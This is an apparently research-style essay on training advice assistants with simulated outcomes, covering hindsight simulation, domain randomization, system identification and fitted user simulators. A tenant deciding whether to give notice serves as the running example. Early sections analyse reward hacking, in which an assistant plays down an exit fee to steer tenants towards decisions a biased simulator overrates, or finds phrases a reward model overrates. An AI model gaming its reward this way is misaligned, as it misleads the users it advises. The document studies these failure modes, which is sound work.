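The first step is easy, but it may hide facts the simulator needs. Suppose the tenant tells the assistant that she shares the lease with a former partner. A simulator given only the fact that she gave notice on 1 March will predict a typical tenant's year. The shop largely avoids this problem because its attribute table contains the facts that determine the score. A designer can write out an invented tenant's circumstances before the conversation and give them to the simulator, but someone has to extract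 a real tenant's circumstances from what she said, which depends partly on what the assistant asked.

Leaving out the conversation can also hide the benefits of good advice. Liang and colleagues define the value of an interaction partly by the user's state of mind afterwards, because that state affects what the user does at every later step. In the shop, the only later step that matters is the purchase, but the tenant goes on making decisions all year. If the assistant tells her to photograph the flat before she leaves, she may win a dispute over her deposit three months later, but a simulator that receives only the date of her notice cannot account for this benefit. A designer could give the conversation to a user simulator that chooses each of her actions, then pass only those actions to the outcome simulator. This fits the paper's formal model, which already separates the person's behaviour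 from how the world works.

The second step is true only for a given decision. Once the tenant has decided to move, the assistant's words cannot change the simulator's error about moving. But the words affect whether she moves, and the error may be different if she stays. For words w and possible decisions d, the expected simulated value is:

E[S | w] = Σ P(d | w) · [ U(d) + e(d) ], summed over the decisions d

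Suppose staying is worth 0.5 and moving is worth 0.3, but the simulator scores staying at 0.5 and moving at 0.7. When an honest assistant gives advice, 30% of tenants move, so its advice scores 0.56 on average but is worth 0.44. Another assistant plays down the exit fee, and 90% of its tenants move. Its advice scores higher, at 0.68, but is worth only 0.32.

This undermines the third step. The assistant cannot change the simulator's errors, but it can steer people towards decisions where those errors favour it, possibly by making false statements. The evaluator offers some protection because it reads both the conversation and the outcome. It may detect that the fee was higher than the assistant claimed, but only if the simulator gets the fee right and includes it in its account of the outcome.

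The assistant's words can also affect its reward without going through the outcome simulator. An evaluator who reads the conversation may rate an answer higher for its warm tone. PPO doesn't run a new simulation for each new answer, so an assistant could still find phrases that the reward model overrates. As in the dishwasher case, a misleading answer can also go unnoticed even when the simulated outcome is correct.

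Liang and colleagues' best reply is that they only claim hindsight simulation is better than immediate ratings. Under immediate ratings, the assistant can make any decision look good, and hindsight simulation prevents this. The remaining errors are tied to decisions, and there are far fewer decisions than possible conversations, so a developer can look for those errors one decision at a time. If the simulator also ranks the decisions correctly for each person, an assistant raises its simulated score by steering people towards the better one. The argument then requires only that the simulator rank decisions correctly, which is a much weaker condition than accuracy.

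The paper's ablation supports this reply. The assistant's own, smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one. With Llama-2-7B and PPO, hindsight training using the smaller model still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the large model was the simulator. Both are far above the result of training on immediate ratings, so using the less accurate simulator lost only a small part of the benefit.

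I don't expect the loss to stay so small for the tenant. In the shop, the experimenters drew each product's features from a list, so option A was suitable in some cases and not in others, and the assistant would gain little from a simulator's bias towards any one letter. Moving to another city is the same kind of decision in every conversation. If the simulator overrates it, training will push the assistant to recommend it to many tenants, whereas people's own mistaken expectations at least differ from person to person.

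## Domain randomization, or training on many varied simulators

Roboticists often change the simulator from trial to trial so that a policy gains little by exploiting the errors of any one version. They call this domain randomization, and an early form of it came out of 1990s experiments on how much random noise a simulator should contain.

### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They measured how the real robot's sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and added random noise. They then designed controllers by artificial evolution, which starts with random neural networks, scores each one on a task in simulation, and breeds new networks from the better ones.

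One task was to move quickly around an arena without hitting anything, and the other was to drive towards a lamp. For each task, the researchers did five evolutionary runs with no noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice as much, for 30 runs in all. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

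| Average match with reality | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers judged the match by eye. Each cell had five runs, so one bad controller can change an average a lot, which makes the individual failures more persuasive than the averages.

One controller from a noiseless run always turned exactly ninety degrees, which in simulation took it around the arena indefinitely and earned a high score. The real robot never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it could not settle into the circuit. Because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things.

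A light-seeking controller from a double-noise run failed for the opposite reason. It had one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors detected a little light, but not enough to drive it forward. In the simulator, the heavy noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced anyway. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

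An outcome simulator could cause either kind of failure. If every simulated landlord replies within two days, the assistant can learn to recommend plans that leave no time for delays. If simulated landlords often waive the exit fee for no reason, it can learn to recommend plans that work only if the user gets lucky.

### Jakobi's method

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, turned these lessons into a method. A controller from an inexact simulator can still work on a real robot if it relies only on things the simulator models and can tolerate the errors in them. The method has three steps:

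1. Choose the base set, which is the set of real interactions between robot and world that the simulator will model and that a controller may rely on. The resulting simulator will also contain implementation aspects, which are features with no counterpart in reality.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can depend on one and still score well reliably.
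3. Vary the modelled base set from trial to trial as well, by enough to cover the simulator's likely errors but not so much that no good controller evolves.

The simulator has to vary from one trial to the next. The double-noise simulator contained plenty of randomness, but its kind and amount were the same in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. If some trials are noisy and others quiet, a controller that depends on noise fails in the quiet ones and its average score drops. Real sensors are noisy too, so Jakobi kept noise within each trial, but he recommended changing its level between trials along with everything else.

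Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze. The Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, and at the junction has to turn towards the side where the light was. In Jakobi's simulation, the robot travelled down one corridor and then jumped, rotated by ninety degrees, into the middle of a second one, so he did not have to simulate the junction. To the robot's short-range sensors, this is the same as a T-maze almost everywhere. The main difference is the wall behind the robot just after the jump, where a real maze has an opening. For that stretch of wall, the simulated sensors returned high values in some trials, low in others and random in others, so a reliable controller had to ignore those readings. Jakobi also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle, and to a smaller degree the response of its wheels and sensors.

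The simulator took about 300 lines of code. Evolution ran for roughly four hours, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then tested one evolved controller in 60 trials on a real Khepera, and it performed satisfactorily in all of them. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although no simulated corridor had been narrower than 13 cm.

This is impressive for such a crude simulator, but Jakobi knew a lot about which features of a corridor matter to a Khepera. He says the hardest part of the second step is finding the implementation aspects, because many arise by accident. For example, if a designer knows only that a sensor reads between 0 and 13, the simulator still has to return a particular number. If it always returns 7, a controller can come to depend on the 7.

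### Later practice and a theory of it

Roboticists later applied the same idea to policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Tobin and colleagues (2017) as an example. It also describes a drone controller that learned to fly by camera from heavily varied computer-generated scenes, and an OpenAI robot hand that learned to handle objects while the simulator varied their friction and appearance. OpenAI later trained a hand that solved a Rubik's cube, widening the range of variation as the policy became more competent, according to *AgentRobustBench*, a study of software agents by Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026). This gradual widening eases the difficulty in Jakobi's third step, because the policy learns to cope with a narrow range before it faces the full one.

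Chen and colleagues asked why such a simple technique should work at all. In their model, the simulator is a set of M possible worlds, each with its own transition rules. Every training trial takes place in a world drawn at random, and the policy does not know which. They assume that training finds the policy π with the highest average value over the whole set, and they measure its shortfall in reality:

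Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real)

V*(real) is the value the best possible policy would get in the real world, and V^π(real) is what π gets there. (The performance gap is a different quantity, which compares one policy in two worlds.) If the real world is one of the M candidates, then up to a constant factor the gap is at most:

D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) )

H is the number of steps in a trial. D is a limit on the average time it takes to get from any state to any other by the best route. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks as trials get longer. Intuitively, the policy can use the early steps to identify its world and then act accordingly. This requires memory, because a policy that responds only to the present state cannot identify its world, and in the worst case it keeps losing at the same rate.

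A short argument from the paper shows why the trained policy's worst-case loss in the real world grows with M. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every one of the M worlds. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so that average is also at most C. But it could lose M × C in the real world and nothing in the others. For infinitely many worlds, Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound that divides by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If a designer widens the ranges until one draw in 100 resembles reality instead of one in ten, the main term of that bound grows tenfold, other things being equal. These are worst-case limits, and an actual policy may lose far less.

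The theory requires memory, which a conversation provides because the assistant can read everything the tenant has said. It can also ask about the break clause before advising her. Training rewards the assistant for finding out which lease she has only if the leases vary between simulated tenants, since otherwise it would gain nothing by asking.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can eventually get from any state to any other, which fits her case badly. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H, the fastest rate possible for any policy. A robot arm that reaches the wrong place can move back, but a tenant who has given notice may not get her flat back, so the guarantee does not cover the decision she asked about.

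She also cannot tell the assistant whether her employer will withdraw the offer, because she doesn't know. When a conversation cannot settle such a question, the designer's choice of range can decide the advice. Suppose the two courses have these values:

| Advice | The offer holds | The employer withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice today | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Wait for a signed contract | 0.7 | 0.6 |

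Waiting is better than giving notice if the chance of withdrawal is above one in six. If a designer draws that chance evenly from 0 to 20%, it averages 10%, and training favours giving notice. If the range is 0 to 50%, the average is 25%, and training favours waiting. A designer with no data could defend either range. A robot can sense its feet slipping on an unfamiliar floor and adjust its next step, but the tenant can't adjust in this way because they give notice only once.

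### Varying a simulated tenancy

To apply Jakobi's method to an outcome simulator, a designer first has to sort the contents of a simulated year.

| Feature of the simulated year | Type | How to vary it between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exit fee and notice period | Base set | Draw from terms that real leases contain |
| Time until a new tenant moves in | Base set | Draw how hard the flat is to let, then a number of weeks |
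| Whether the employer keeps its offer | Base set | Draw a probability, then draw the event |
| People's names | Implementation aspect | Draw from a long list |
| Order of telling | Implementation aspect | Begin with the job, the landlord or the money |
| Tone | Implementation aspect | Ask for a cheerful letter, a complaint or a dry log |
| A story's pull towards resolution | Implementation aspect | Fix the events first and stop the account in a random month |

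It is not always obvious which details belong in the base set. An applicant's name belongs there if landlords in the new city treat applicants differently according to their names, even though a name looks incidental.

The pull towards resolution is the most troublesome implementation aspect here, because it can change what happens as well as how the account reads. A model trained on many stories may tend to resolve trouble. If things usually work out by December for simulated tenants who take a risk, the assistant can learn to recommend risks. Changing the tone may not help, since cheerful letters and dry logs could both end well. Jakobi's second step works only if the varied versions have nothing in common that a policy could use. It is safer to have a program draw the events and the language model write them up. The model can still make a lost deposit sound trivial, but it can't change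 whether the landlord returns the money.

Domain randomization requires more variation than a language model supplies by writing a different year each time it runs. With a fixed prompt and fixed facts, those years all come from one distribution. Suppose the landlord finds a new tenant within a month in 70% of them. The assistant can rely on that rate in every trial, much as the light-seeking robot relied on its noise. Domain randomization would change the distribution, so that the flat is easy to let in some trials and hard in others.

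A developer can also vary the simulator without training anything, to check whether a single verdict is stable. Suppose the simulator scores waiting for the contract above giving notice today. The developer reruns the simulation for both pieces of advice with different names, order and tone, but the same lease and job. If the preference reverses in a third of the reruns, it depends heavily on how the scenario is written and deserves little trust.

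The developer then keeps the writing fixed and varies the facts. The verdict may now be right to change. If giving notice scores higher whenever the employer is very reliable, the advice depends on how firm the offer is, and the assistant should ask about that. During training, the developer averages scores over variations in both the writing and the facts, but in a test, averaging would hide why the verdict changed.

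The developer also needs to test the assistant on some variation kept out of training. Otherwise, a good result may mean only that the assistant has learned to handle the simulators it trained on.

### Results with language models

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues applied domain randomization to language models that call tools, such as a search service or a database. They compiled 22 kinds of disturbance from bug reports and published research. These include typing errors in the request, two tools with the same name, misleading descriptions of a tool's speed or cost, and calls that time out. In an existing reinforcement-learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model, they replaced the roughly 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. They used 16 of the 22 kinds of disturbance and left out the six runtime errors, such as timeouts.

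The agent trained this way reached 64% accuracy on undisturbed tasks, about the same as one trained on clean examples. Misleading tool information lowered the clean-trained agent's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the randomized agent's by 33. Runtime errors, which neither agent had met in training, lowered their accuracy by 31.5 and 23.1 points, respectively. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute the randomized agent's smaller drop under runtime errors to persistence, because it retried failed calls more often.

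This is encouraging for the tenant's case because it suggests that variation can teach a habit that works outside the training range. An assistant that has practised on many different leases might learn to ask what the lease says, which would help with a clause that no simulated lease contained. Training on the relevant disturbance still helped more. Training only on noisy text and confusing lists of tools raised accuracy under misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when the researchers included misleading information in a training set of the same size.

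The test disturbances were also artificial. The researchers modelled them on real failures but inserted them into benchmark tasks, so the study measures transfer to new simulated conditions, not to live use.

For simulated people, the nearest equivalent is to vary their personalities. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares assistants that differ only in the user simulator they trained with. The simplest simulator is a language model playing a typical user. Another gives the model a random persona for each conversation, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. A third was trained on messages from real users. The researchers then had other language models judge how well each assistant handled tasks from real conversations.

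| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the original assistant | Score with an unfamiliar simulated user (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-play with random personas | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 82.8 |

On the second measure, random personas produced about two-fifths of the improvement that real messages did. The comparison may favor the third simulator, because the unfamiliar simulated user had also learned from real messages. But the plain simulator also did poorly in a study with 283 people. The assistant trained on plain role-play won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement, while the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. The researchers did not test the persona-trained assistant with people.

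Random personas are limited by the designer's list and by how the language model plays each entry on it. If the model plays an impatient tenant as someone who politely asks for a shorter answer, the assistant gets no practice with a tenant who stops replying.

### When simulators share a mistake

Suppose a developer uses five language models as outcome simulators. Their estimates of the chance that the employer will withdraw the offer are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7%, but the real chance is 20%. Domain randomization over these five simulators would not meet the condition behind the theory of Chen and colleagues, because the real chance lies outside their range. With the values in the earlier table, giving notice today comes out best in all five. A stability test would therefore show full agreement, even though waiting for the contract is better.

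How likely this is depends on whether the models' errors are independent. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that errors in real sensors are often not independent. She placed two light sensors an inch apart, each with its own circuit board and battery, and recorded them for a minute. Their readings had a correlation of 0.05 with a bulb one foot away, 0.85 with the bulb two feet away, and 0.98 in a darkened room. Simulators at the time usually gave each sensor independent noise.

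Meeden split the noise into a part shared by a group of sensors and a part specific to each sensor. She evolved controllers under the old and new noise models, tested them on a Khepera robot, and then continued evolving them on the robot. At 5% noise, the new model led to better final performance, with an average score of 0.795 against 0.763. The difference was not statistically significant before the further evolution on the robot, and at 10% noise the two models did about equally well. Her measurements are strong evidence that sensor noise can be correlated, but only weak evidence that modelling the correlation helps transfer.

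Language models trained on much the same text could share errors for a similar reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier work cited in the paper typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A standard formula shows what such a correlation does to an average of several forecasts. If n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

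σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ) / n ]

With a correlation of 0.77, five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models can never raise that above 1.3. Five people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8. The 0.77 probably overstates how many mistaken beliefs the models share, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. For example, if an employer withdrew a firm offer, all of them would look wrong.

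Questions with a known answer avoid this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is closer to the tenant's case, since her outcome also depends partly on law. When models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

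More accurate models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models agree more often when they are both wrong. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

User simulators resemble each other as well. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* compares 24 of them with real users on coding and writing tasks. For each task, the researchers took 5,000 real conversations and had every simulator pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence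 (0 means no difference) to compare how often each simulator's conversations and the real ones fell into each cluster.

Many of the simulators were much more like each other than any of them was like real users. The divergence between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of the 552 comparisons. The smallest divergence between a simulator and real users was 0.246 on coding, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.411 on writing. Two matched groups of real users differed by only 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing.

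The researchers then tested 11 pairs of simulators, choosing one of the two at random for each conversation. The table gives the divergence from real users for five of the pairs.

| Pair | Coding: better member alone | Coding: pair | Writing: better member alone | Writing: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gemma-4-31B | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.537 | 0.514 |
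| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.479 | 0.491 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

Each of the first two pairs did better than either of its members on both tasks, as the researchers had hoped would happen with simulators that behave in complementary ways. But the gains were small. On coding, the best pair closed about a tenth of the gap between Gemini alone and real users. Some pairs did worse than their better member, so adding a simulator for variety can make the set less realistic.

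A mixture of simulators also cannot produce behaviour that all its members lack. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated too few terse, businesslike users and too many friendly, grateful ones. Pairing it with another simulator helps only if the other one produces more of the terse users. The study also doesn't show whether the same models would agree on an employer's reliability.

For a risk like the withdrawn offer, a designer can widen the range without relying on the language models' opinions by having the program that draws events set the chance at 20 or 30% in some trials. The advice then depends on how often the designer includes such trials, which is a reason to fit the range to records of real job offers. This remedy works only for risks that somebody has listed. If the tenant's new building needs a year of repairs, and that possibility was missing from both the designer's list and the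 models' predictions, no setting in the program will produce it.

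## System identification, or fitting the simulator to real data

Domain randomization requires a range for every uncertain property, and a designer with no data has to guess that range. When roboticists can take measurements, they use them to estimate the property instead, which they call system identification. In the simplest case, only one number is unknown.

Suppose a simulator has to predict how far a wooden block slides across a floor, and the engineer does not know the friction coefficient μ. The engineer launches the real block at 2 m/s, and it stops after 0.8 m. Friction slows a sliding block at a rate of μ · g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A block with starting speed v therefore stops after a distance d = v² / (2 · μ · g), which rearranges to:

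μ = v² / (2 · g · d) = 4 / (2 · 9.81 · 0.8) ≈ 0.25

With that value, the simulator predicts that a block launched at 3 m/s will slide 1.8 m, and the engineer can check this with another launch.

The block's mass does not appear in the formula, because a heavier block presses harder on the floor and meets proportionally more friction. The engineer therefore can't learn the mass from sliding distances, no matter how many times they launch the block. A property is identifiable if the available data can single out its value. Sliding distances make the friction identifiable, but finding the mass takes a different measurement, such as weighing the block.

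A fitted value can also be wrong even though it reproduces the data exactly. Suppose the floor slopes down by one degree in the direction of the launch, but the simulator models it as level. The true coefficient is then about 0.27, and the fitted 0.25 is too low because it includes the effect of the slope. If the engineer launches the block the other way, it stops after 0.70 m, but the simulator still predicts 0.80 m.

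### Fitting more than one number

Motors rarely have such a simple formula. In ANYmal, a four-legged robot, each motor drives its joint through a spring, and the torque at the joint depends on delays and friction along the way. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) recorded the real joints as they moved them, then used the recordings to train a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors (how far it was from its commanded position). Their simulator used the network for the motors and ordinary physics for the rest of the body. Policies trained in this simulator ran on the real ANYmal without further training.

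A designer could build an outcome simulator from parts in the same way. Besides the program that works out the exit fee, it could include a statistical model, fitted to letting records, that predicts how long the flat stands empty. The language model would then have less to predict.

Recordings made before training may not cover the movements that a new policy makes. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, therefore return to the robot between rounds of training:

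1. They train a policy in simulators whose parameters they draw from a distribution.
2. They run the policy on the real robot a few times and record the movements.
3. They run the same policy in simulation with many different parameter values and compare these runs with the recordings.
4. They shift the distribution towards the values that match best, keeping the shift small, and train again.

Their robots learned to swing a peg on a rope into a hole and to open a drawer. The method adjusts the simulator until simulated and real movements match, whereas Guzman and colleagues tuned their models directly for reward.

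Offline domain randomization avoids the repeated trials. It fits the distribution once, to a fixed set of recordings, and then trains the policy on simulators drawn from it. One such method, DROPO, searches for the distribution that makes the recordings most probable. If ξ stands for the physical parameters and p_φ for a normal distribution whose mean and spread are φ, it maximizes:

Σ log E[ P_ξ( s′ | s, a ) ], summed over the recorded steps, with ξ drawn from p_φ

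DROPO fits a distribution over simulator parameters to recordings of which state followed each action. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reports that DROPO transferred better on standard benchmarks than uniform randomization and two earlier fitting methods. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters as recordings accumulate, and its spread shrinks to zero. The randomization therefore only covers what limited data leave uncertain.

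Two of the assumptions are hard to meet for advice. First, as in the theory of Chen and colleagues, the real system has to be one of the candidate simulators, which is not true in the sloping floor example. Second, the true parameters have to be identifiable, meaning that no other distribution reproduces the real system's behaviour in the situations the data cover. If no recorded tenant shared a lease, we cannot use the recordings to tell apart two simulators that differ only on shared leases.

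### What there is to fit in a language-model simulator

The settings of an outcome simulator and its user simulator are more varied than a physics engine's list of parameters.

| Setting | Example for the tenant | Data that could fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | The chance that an employer withdraws an offer | Records of job offers |
| Persona mix | The share of simulated tenants who are cautious, rushed or in debt | Profiles of people who ask for such advice |
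| Prompt | An instruction that she hesitates before giving notice | Conversations and the decisions that followed |
| Weights | The billions of numbers that determine what the model writes | The same records, in larger amounts |

Of the simulator's parameters, base rates are most like a friction coefficient, provided that a program draws the events. If employers withdrew 12 of 200 recorded offers, the estimated chance of withdrawal is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10%, and the program can draw a value from that range for each trial. In the earlier example, waiting for a signed contract was better only if the chance of withdrawal was above one in six. The whole range is below that, so giving notice today is better, as long as the tenant's employer resembles the recorded ones.

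A designer can also take the mix of personas from data. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) extracts profiles from real conversations and samples them according to how common similar profiles are, so rare kinds of users stay rare in the simulation.

A prompt has no true value for the developer to find, and many different prompts can make a model behave identically on all the recorded cases but differently on a case missing from the records. The developer can choose among these prompts only by collecting data on that kind of case.

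Even two plain numbers can be impossible to separate. Suppose a developer learns that an assistant's advice helped 20% of the people who received it. If f is the share who follow the advice, h is the share of followers whom it helps, and nobody else benefits, this result fixes only the product:

f · h = 0.20

| | Share who follow | Share of followers helped | Helped overall | Predicted if 90% follow |
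|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice that many ignore | 50% | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Weaker advice that most accept | 80% | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |

A simulator with either pair of values reproduces the record perfectly, but the two pairs imply different ways to improve the assistant. If the advice is good but many people ignore it, a more persuasive assistant would nearly double the benefit. If most people already follow the advice, more persuasion would add little, and the developer needs to improve the advice itself. Following up with another 10,000 people would measure the 20% more precisely but wouldn't show which pair is correct.

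The developer can measure f and h separately by asking each person whether they followed the advice. A robot's log provides the equivalent information automatically because it records every step. Even with the tenant's answer, the developer would still not know how she would have fared if she had chosen differently.

### Fitting simulated people

Most attempts to fit text simulators to people concern the user simulator, because conversations are easy to collect. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) simulates a person searching for information in conversation, and compares fitting the model by adjusting its prompt with fitting it by adjusting its weights. The organizers of iKAT, a public test collection, wrote the reference messages, so these only approximate what ordinary searchers type. With its default prompt, the model averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in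 the reference messages.

A classifier trained to tell simulated messages from reference ones measured the remaining difference. Its score was the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random simulated message as more artificial than a random reference message. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| How they fitted the simulator | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
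| Reference messages as examples in the prompt | 0.94 |
| Best of the prompt methods | 0.84 |
| Weights fine-tuned on reference messages | 0.45 |

Editing the prompt changed the features that are easy to count, but the classifier could still find others. An automatic loop that rewrote the prompt cut the average message to 11.0 words and raised the share of polite messages from 21% to 39%, when the target was 12%.

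For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters. They then ran four more rounds in which the model wrote several versions of each message and was trained on those the classifier scored as most human. The AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.50, so most of the improvement had already come from ordinary fine-tuning. Three people who read whole dialogues identified the default simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this to mean that readers cannot tell it from a real user. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so a reader who scored 4 probably noticed a difference and took the simulated user for the human.

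Fitting the simulator changed how well the search system appeared to work. On the harder of two test sets, the reference users' searches found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the default simulator's searches found something relevant 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's 14%. A developer who relied on the default simulator would have greatly overestimated how well the search system worked. The ranking of search systems did not change, since it came from a separate model that judged the results.

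Matching how people write is easier than matching what they think. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) gathered 216,000 public responses by 26,000 people, including book reviews, comments on news videos and replies to strangers' personal problems. They trained on earlier material and tested on later material, except for chat conversations. A judge model scored how closely the points in each simulated response matched those in the person's real one.

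An 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.5% without extra training. After fine-tuning to imitate people's responses, it scored 6.5%, apparently because it learned surface habits such as emojis and lost the substance of the responses. HumanLM's method also trains the model to state the person's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and manner of communicating, and rewards it for states that fit the real response. It scored 13.2%. In a live test with 111 people, 55.9% rated its response as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative.

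The same kind of fine-tuning made AutoSim's messages hard to detect but made these responses less accurate. The two tasks are very different, but the tenant's decision is more like the second, because it depends on what she values rather than how she writes.

The HumanLM team first tried to fit their simulators to responses written by language models, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes training one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing budget. The reward, which measured how similar the model's responses were to those in the data, climbed steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data.

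To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of response was to Qwen3-8B, an open model. GPT-4o-mini's responses were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while human responses were less predictable and much more varied. For example, some people had mocked the question, while the models gave balanced answers. An outcome simulator fitted to model-written stories about tenancies could show the same steady progress while learning nothing about tenants. Wu and Khatua's result comes from one experiment with one measure of similarity, and they think a small amount of real data might still help generate more useful synthetic data.

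### Realistic people and wrong results

Another approach puts a description of a real person into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. For each person, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 instructions about style, such as leaving out full stops or using "hmm" to hesitate, with examples from the person's messages. WildChat's users are mostly young, and the pool of people aged 55 or over contained only 38 profiles.

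The researchers then simulated 600 real conversations with and without profiles, after removing any examples taken from the conversation being tested. A judge compared each simulated user with the real one on five dimensions. Profiles raised the average match from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without profiles. The average for the other four dimensions, which concern manner and style, rose from about 7% to 33%, so most simulated users still did not match the real ones on these. GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant and also judged the results, so its biases may have affected every stage.

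Zhu and colleagues also tested a customer-service agent with simulated customers, played by six different models, and gave the customers random profiles. The profiles lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, although results for individual customer models ranged from a 15.5-point fall to a 7.3-point rise. They interpret the average drop as realistic difficulty. In one failure, a customer with a terse profile asked to cancel two bookings without saying which, and the agent cancelled four. A real customer might have been more careful with their own flights, but the test included no real customers for comparison.

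Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, made that comparison using 483 recorded customer-service sessions, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. They replayed each session with a simulated version of the same customer and measured how far the agent's success rate was from 61%. Their own method, CUE, encodes a real session as a list of numbers and turns them into instructions for the simulator.

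| Model playing the customer | Error with no persona | Error with RealUserSim | Error with CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 43 points | 35 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 11 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 32 points | 12 points |

Adding RealUserSim's profiles made the success rate less accurate with all three models. The comparison is not neutral, because Kantharuban and Mueller were testing a rival to their own method, and RealUserSim ran without its example messages in these replays. But with Llama, their own method also did worse than using no persona, so the problem is not limited to RealUserSim.

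They also found a case that resembles the 20% example. When they drew new profiles instead of replaying the recorded customers, RealUserSim with GPT 5.4 Mini came within 5 points of the human success rate, closer than any other method with that model. But the share of failures caused by the customer rather than the agent was off by 38 points, so a developer who used this simulator to decide what to fix would probably fix the wrong thing.

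The same split appeared when people wrote documents with an assistant's help. With GPT 5.4 Mini, CUE and RealUserSim had similar average errors on the quality of the interaction (1.33 and 1.39 on a scale from 1 to 10), but their errors on the quality of the finished document were 2.21 and 5.80.

### When the assistant changes

Even a simulator that fits the data perfectly describes only how people behaved with the assistants in that data, but a developer training a new assistant needs to know how people will behave with the new one.

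The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that parameters fitted under an old policy can give wrong predictions for a new one if people change their decision rules when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Governments were predicting the effects of new policies with models fitted to past data, which came from households and firms that had adapted to the old policies. A household that saves a one-off tax rebate, for example, may spend its rebates once they arrive every year.

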